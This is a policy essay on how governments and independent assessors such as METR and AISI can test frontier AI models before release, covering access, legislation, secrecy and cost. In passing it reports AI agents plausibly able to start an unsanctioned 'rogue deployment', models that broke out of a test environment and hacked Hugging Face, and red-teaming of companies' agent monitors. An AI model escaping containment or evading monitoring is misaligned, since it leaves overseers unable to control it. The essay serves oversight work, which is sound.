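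Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggested that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, less than a year away. The extrapolation is long, starts from a rate that might be only 1.3, and relies on estimates he allowed could be wrong. Testers have reason to worry even without it. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, the company now makes about as much progress during six weeks of internal use as it previously made in twelve.

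A faster pace is also hard to recognise from finished models. Suppose a company releases a model every four months, and its rate of progress doubles just after a release. The next model will reflect eight months of progress at the old rate, so testers will find it four months ahead of the trend. They can't tell from one result whether the company had a single breakthrough or is now moving faster. The following model will be eight months ahead, which is much clearer evidence, but by then the company will have been working at the new speed for eight months. AISI faced the same uncertainty over Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the spring.

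Someone inside the company could notice sooner, though perhaps not with much confidence. Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. An official who read only the public version would have seen a firmer conclusion than Anthropic had reached.

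In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July.

### What government tests cover

Much of AISI's and CAISI's public work is about misuse, especially hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. They have published less on automated AI research and on loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and people can't stop it.

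| Ability | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Short challenges and cyber ranges | Public and in-house hacking tests |
| Biology and chemistry | Expert-level questions and, for some models, studies of how much people benefit from the model's help | Tests with help from other agencies; the DualChem questions |
| AI research | Software engineering tasks | Tasks on improving machine-learning models, in the 2024 tests |
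| Loss of control | Whether models sabotage safety research or attack without authorisation; how well companies' monitoring works | Not among the "demonstrable risks" it names as its focus |

AISI covers more of the relevant risks, and its work on sabotage and monitoring would be directly useful if a company's internal agents began to misbehave. CAISI's 2024 tests measured an ability that matters for automated research, but CAISI now emphasises hacking, biology and chemistry in its public descriptions. The federal scheme is narrower still, since a model much better at research but no better at hacking would not reach its classified threshold.

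More tests of finished models would not be enough to catch every jump inside a company. A test on set tasks can show that a model could do a researcher's job, but not how much of the company's research it is already doing. In March 2025 METR advised the US government to also track how far leading American developers had automated their research and how much they relied on AI.

The tests are also becoming less informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were becoming harder to measure, even in public models, which anyone can study for as long as they like. Government testers with a few weeks' access to an unreleased model have a harder job.

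Outsiders have less evidence about a model's risks while it is still private, as Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6 shows. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research, and relied partly on a survey of staff. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. The sample was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because its own tests of the model supported it and there were no public reports that the model had automated any key field. If Opus 4.6 had stayed internal, METR would have had much less reason to agree, because a lack of public reports means little when the public can't use the model.

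### Assessment inside the company

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by contrast, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information such as how they used AI internally. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview during that period, so METR may have been examining it weeks before the public knew it existed.

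METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. A test of how well a model answers biology questions could not have found this, because the risk depends on what access the company gives its agents and how closely it watches them. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR judged it more promising to assess a whole company periodically than to assess one model when it goes public.

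In October 2026 METR followed this with a proposal for better informing the public about the risk of losing control of AI. Independent assessors would examine unreleased models, internal records of how companies use their models, and a series of checkpoints saved during training, which would show when an ability appeared. Assessors also need enough computing power to run the models with very large token budgets, since AISI found that some hacking abilities appear only then.

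Anthropic has gone furthest towards such an arrangement. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team now had "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

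The November assessment had better terms than an earlier review of the August report. For that earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it didn't ask for any redactions. For the November assessment, METR saw far more and had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on anything Anthropic had removed.

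Assessors would have to be present most of the time to solve the timing problem. If they visited every three months and a jump was equally likely on any day, they would start work six and a half weeks after the jump on average. Mythos Preview went from first internal use to limited release in six weeks, so quarterly visits would often be no quicker than an ordinary test before release.

It is also unclear how soon a government would hear about a problem. METR writes for the public, and Anthropic can remove information before publication. In an emergency, someone would need to be able to warn officials the same day. METR partners with AISI, which might help, but ministers would need a firm agreement with the company about who may pass on what information.

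For now, a non-profit sometimes has better access to models than a government does. METR's *Updates* lists its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, the day the model came out. AISI apparently had not received the model.

### Secrecy, cost and security

Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer, because assessors need the information that companies most want to protect. In November METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, because a detailed account of how Anthropic had sped up its research might help its rivals do the same, which would make the problem worse.

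But readers then have to trust METR's judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is a poor basis for safety standards, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Two competent assessors could disagree about the same records, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *Total research transparency would be nice* adds the practical complaint that evaluators have to justify in advance each piece of information they want to publish.

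Anthropic answers that evaluators can see the evidence redacted from public view, then publish their reasoning and conclusions. A government could also have its own cleared staff read that evidence. CAISI would be well placed to do this because it already has agreements that support testing in classified settings. Outsiders still couldn't check the conclusion, but officials would no longer depend on a single non-profit's reading. Britain would find this harder, because most of the companies are American and the US government has shown that it may object.

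Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) points to social ties between METR's staff and employees of AI companies, and notes that Anthropic can revoke METR's access. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that others have attacked some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. METR accepted free tokens from Anthropic for the November assessment but no payment, and its criticism of the February report suggests that it doesn't simply approve what the company writes. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. If METR found something alarming, Anthropic could ignore it or end the arrangement, and AISI's access has the same weakness.

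The cost looks manageable for a rich country. METR had two and a half people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, which would have cost a government about $185,000 in staff at IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year for a technical employee. Keeping a team that size at each of the five companies that have agreements with CAISI would cost about $4.4 million a year. That is about 5% of AISI's budget but 44% of CAISI's $10 million, so CAISI would need more money or have to give up much of its existing work.

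Finding testers may be harder than paying them. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, partly to track whether AI has begun to improve itself. Yet *The situation we are in* quotes METR as saying it feels "woefully under-resourced" and can't keep up with the assessments that companies and governments request. Routine testing would help, because AISI's testers already know how to read long transcripts and spot a model that is cheating. They would mainly need to learn how to interpret a company's internal data.

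Outside assessors also add to the risk of theft. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models, and in May attackers probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and then spent more on security.

Working on the company's premises and equipment reduces this risk, because the most sensitive material doesn't have to leave the building, but it also makes it easier for the company to shut the assessors out. Assessors can also improve a company's security. METR staff spent three weeks this spring attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and a METR employee did the same at OpenAI in the autumn with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. Both exercises found weaknesses that the companies hadn't known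 about. An ordinary test before release would not have examined these systems.

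## Could law or other arrangements make readiness less dependent on goodwill?

METR's team at Anthropic and AISI's early tests depend on the company's permission, and AISI's tests can also depend on the US government's. A law could give testers a right of access instead, as EU law now partly does. Such a right would matter most in a capability jump, when a company has the most reason to refuse. But it wouldn't provide people who know how to test the model, and a British law would be hard to use against an American company if the US government objected. Firmer agreements and steadier funding could come sooner, though neither would force an unwilling developer to share.

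### What the EU can now demand

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the Commission gained the power that day to demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and demand access to it (Article 92), order a company to fix problems (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101).

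The European Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request, and it can restrict a model's sale, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The fines go up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to test models but doesn't require it to. After consulting a board of member states, the office can evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk across the EU, or when the company's documents don't settle whether it has complied. Developers must evaluate the riskiest models themselves, but they can put a model on sale without any government having tested it.

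The AI Office also has to know that a model is worth testing. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The enforcement powers had not yet taken effect, so the incident wasn't a fair test of them. But AISI and CAISI hear about many new models early because they talk to the developers regularly, and a legal right doesn't create that contact.

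The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models pose the greatest risks, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. By early December, there was no public sign that it had used Article 92 to test a model.

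*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible has 36 people. This is about a third as many as AISI has technical staff. Lack of practice may be a bigger problem than size, since there is no public evidence that the unit has tested a series of unreleased models as AISI has. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to run an evaluation, so in an emergency it could hire a company such as Apollo Research, if one had staff available at short notice.

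The right may also be weakest for the models that matter most. In September Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. If a developer doesn't offer a model in the EU, the Commission may have no clear legal authority over that model. The Commission would still have some influence over Anthropic, which sells other models in the EU and would presumably want to sell Mythos 5.1's successors there. Officials might get a briefing that way, but they could hardly count on getting the model itself within days.

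### The American bills

The United States has no comparable law, but members of Congress have made three major proposals. The text of the SAFE AI Act came out on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later, according to Targeted News Service. The third, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, revises a bill from July.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who does the testing and whether it has to happen before release. The table compares them with the laws already in force and the situation in Britain.

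| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests | Is a test before release guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | The developer, and the AI Office if it chooses | Only the developer's own |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators | Yes, and before internal use too |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced | Independent verification organisations | In effect, since release needs approval |
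| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Independent verification organisations | Apparently not; no binding federal safety standards |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The developer | No, only reporting |
| United Kingdom | No access law | AISI, by invitation | No |

A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would also guarantee a test. It would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Department of Energy before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill has not become law.

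One argument for compulsion is that some companies don't take part voluntarily. Schiff favours placing independent monitors inside AI companies, and argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that only legislation can make all of them accept one. Anthropic has let METR in, but Meta has yet to announce even an ordinary testing agreement with CAISI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups argued similarly in a letter to the Senate that companies decide how far voluntary openness goes. They want independent evaluation to be compulsory both before companies use a model internally and before they release it.

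The SAFE AI Act comes closest to this. It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use. This would also solve most of the timing problem with tests at launch. The evaluators would get constant practice and an unbroken series of baseline scores, so the Act is the only one of the three bills that would clearly improve staff, tools and access together.

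Testing this often could take a large share of CAISI's budget. If five companies each give their staff a new model version every month, and six people spend a week on a light test of each version, the government needs about eight full-time testers, each working 45 weeks a year. If six people instead spend four weeks on a full test of each version, it needs about 32, who would cost $11 million a year at IFP's estimate. That is about three-quarters of CAISI's 2026 budget of roughly $15 million, which also has to pay for computing and the center's other work. The sensible course would be to run light tests on most versions and full tests on the ones that look unusual.

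The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals, gives the main reason for caution about compulsory testing. A testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity, so the center would first need staff and tools that can keep up with every release. If the law came before the staff, officials would have to delay harmless models or approve models that nobody had examined properly. The counterargument is that Congress can fund the staff in the same law and has rarely shown much interest in paying for testers without such a law.

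MONITOR and FRONTIER would need fewer government testers because both rely on independent organisations. That is cheaper for the taxpayer, but testing experience would build up outside government. After a few years, the people who knew how to spot a garbled command or a cheating model would work for private verifiers, and officials would read their reports. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry. Congress could keep the private verifiers and still require companies to give CAISI a copy of each model, though this would mean testing some models twice.

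Even without a new law, a White House body called the SI Force has already told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, Hashim and colleagues report. This may produce more testing, but the auditors will work for the developers, so the government won't gain its own staff with testing experience.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also not take effect until 18 months after it passed. At AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, the length of cyber task that models can complete would grow about fourteenfold over that period (2^(18/4.7)). CAISI could use the delay to hire and practise, which may take months: Hogarth's team in Britain needed about eight to start testing from almost nothing. But the Commerce Secretary would gain the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. During those 18 months, the Secretary could stop a model but would still depend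 on voluntary access for independent evidence about whether to do so.

Congress can draft bills quickly. *Congress moves at tech pace* counts seven weeks from the June discussion draft to the first FRONTIER Act. Passing a bill is much harder, and SAFE has only one Republican sponsor. The SAFE sponsors said they were still seeking advice on the text in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

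A new law could leave the government weaker. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill to lawmakers, and Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. In June, officials used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market within a week. A statute with a narrower power and a slower procedure might encourage courts to ask why officials had not used it instead of export controls.

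### Britain's missing law

In July 2024 the British government said it would seek legislation to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. No bill giving AISI a right of access appears to have followed, and in June 2026 the government still planned to rely on each sector's regulators.

Parliament could require developers to give the government access to a model as a condition of selling it in Britain. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the other leading developers have British customers. But Britain is a small market compared with the United States, and a developer might delay its British launch. In September, such a law would also have required Anthropic to share access when the American government had asked it not to, and the company would probably have obeyed its own government.

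Even so, the law might have helped a little. A company that wanted to share with AISI could have told the White House that withholding a model would break British law, and American officials would have had to take that into account. Under the present arrangement, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had any legal reason to resist the request.

### What disclosure laws add

Laws requiring disclosure are easier to pass than laws requiring testing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus around rules that make developers publish safety frameworks explaining how they assess and reduce risks. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is the leading example and has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

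*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, explains the reasoning behind the law. Policymakers may write bad rules if they act early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies some means of checking it. The evidence can then inform later laws.

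SB 53 also covers models that a company has not released. A large developer must explain in its published framework how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

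This gives officials a view of the period before release, when government testers are normally absent, but only through the company's own account. Even if the company noticed a jump and described it clearly, a quarterly summary would arrive about six and a half weeks after the jump on average, as would a quarterly visit from outside assessors. Officials in California would also have to recognise the significance of the summary and tell someone who could test the model.

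Incident reports would be quicker, but a sudden rise in ability is not itself an incident. SB 53 gives a company 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. If a new model is ten times better at hacking than the last one but has not yet harmed or deceived anyone, this rule does not require the company to report it.

The definition of a reportable incident needs care too. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act did not limit reporting to incidents that caused actual harm, but unlike the state laws, it did not cover a model deceiving its developer to escape control or monitoring. Such deception could be one of the first signs of a dangerous jump in capability inside a company.

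Disclosure doesn't directly improve government testers' skills or give them a model to practise on. Its defenders can fairly answer that it helps a testing body decide where to look and costs a company much less than a testing requirement. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues don't treat disclosure as sufficient. They want California to strengthen its system for independent evaluation, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

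The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, proposed in Congress, would give CAISI some of that last task. It would direct the center to track how far AI systems can do AI research on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. If this tracking included regular data from inside the companies, CAISI could notice faster progress before it showed up in a finished model.

### What governments could do without a new access law

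Governments could start on several other measures while legislatures argue about access. These would protect different parts of readiness.

| Measure | Staff | Tools | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and exit clauses | Little effect | Time to record a last set of scores | Delays a loss |
| Agreement between allies | Could share the work | Comparable tests and results | A second route to a model |
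| Multi-year funding | Longer contracts and a reserve | New cyber ranges and more computing time | No direct effect |
| Work that needs no early access | Keeps specialists employed | More users and developers for Inspect | No direct effect |

A notice period would stop a company from ending its cooperation overnight, but it would not have prevented the autumn lapse, because Anthropic and OpenAI were not leaving their arrangements with AISI and a British agreement can't bind the White House. In a better clause, the developer would promise to tell AISI the same day if another government asked it to withhold a model, and to hand the model over as soon as the request ended. AISI could then at least have warned ministers which model it couldn't assess. A company might break the promise under pressure, but a government that buys its products could put the clause in a binding contract and make breaking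 it expensive.

The more direct remedy is an agreement with Washington. The August framework is unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as uncertain whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A written agreement could settle this. It could also let AISI test during the same weeks as US agencies, as it did in 2024, which would answer the American concern about letting foreigners test first. AISI could also agree to use a secure American facility when a model is too sensitive to send abroad.

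A president could withdraw from an informal understanding as quickly as officials made the September request. A treaty would be more durable, and Britain and the United States have exchanged nuclear secrets under one since 1958. But a new treaty could take years to negotiate and might still contain an exception for national security. Britain would also need to offer something in return. Its best offer is probably AISI itself, because CAISI is short of staff and could use a second team with its own cyber ranges. Britain would have to keep AISI in good condition for this to work.

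Multi-year funding would help make readiness less dependent on goodwill. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a stronger CAISI with sustained funding, special hiring powers and separate divisions for evaluations, emergency response and research. The June draft of the American bill would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and higher pay for critical experts, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). By IFP's estimate, the $100 million could pay for about 285 people if none of it were spent on computing.

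Authorising money only permits spending it, and Congress would still have to provide it each year. Staff in a separate emergency division could also get out of practice if they waited for emergencies while colleagues did all the testing. Staff could rotate between the emergency division and the testing teams, so that the people on call had tested a model in the past few months. Even a generous budget wouldn't give the government access to a closed model, but it could keep experienced staff through a lapse.

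Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose work for AISI that would remain useful whether or not developers share early. They suggest that AISI support British companies that evaluate AI systems. It could develop Inspect into an industry standard and help write the requirements for firms that check AI used in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which already certifies testing bodies in other fields, could then certify the firms that meet them. They also suggest that AISI work with ARIA, a government research agency, on ways to verify claims about AI systems and trace the actions of AI agents.

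The main benefit for readiness would be a larger pool of people trained on the same tools. If AISI had too many models to test at once, certified firms could lend it testers who already knew Inspect. But some of those firms would depend on AI developers for business, so AISI would need rules on conflicts of interest. Writing the standards would also take its experts away from testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that supporting the industry would require ministers to widen AISI's mandate. The research is closer to what AISI already does and is probably the safer addition.

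### Is a right worth more than practice?

Britain has experience testing AI models but relies on developers to grant access, whereas the EU now has a legal right of access but little known experience using it. Neither has faced a major jump in AI capability since the EU's powers took effect, so we can't yet tell from comparing them whether the legal right or the experience matters more.

The chance that testers reach a sound answer about a model is the chance that they get it in time multiplied by the chance that they succeed once they have it. Suppose that in a capability jump, a voluntary arrangement gives practised testers a 60% chance of access and they succeed 80% of the time when they get it. Their overall chance of a sound answer is 48%. If a law raises the chance of access to 95%, but the government's testers are beginners who succeed only 30% of the time with access, the overall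 chance falls to about 29%.

With access at 95% in this invented example, the law does better than the voluntary arrangement as long as the testers' success rate stays above about 51% (0.48/0.95). In a country with good testers, companies would have to become much less helpful to cancel the law's benefit. They might hand over a model without the engineer who can explain its faults, but experienced testers could make up for some of that missing help themselves.

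But if companies would have shared an ordinary model 95% of the time anyway, the law adds almost nothing to access, and any loss of cooperation makes the tests worse. That loss might be smaller if a separate regulator imposed the fines and the testers had no role in enforcement. Companies might still be guarded, though, because the regulator would presumably see the testers' results.

Practice in testing models has some value even without a legal right of access to them. AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 within a week of its release, and AISI kept testing OpenAI's models while it lacked access to Anthropic's. A legal right lets officials demand documents and may deter a company from hiding a problem, but it is less useful for judging a model if officials have no practice in testing. This favours paying for testers now and making access compulsory as soon as there are enough of them to use it.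 The order matters less if a law funds testers immediately and starts compulsory tests later, as long as the testers work on real models in the meantime.
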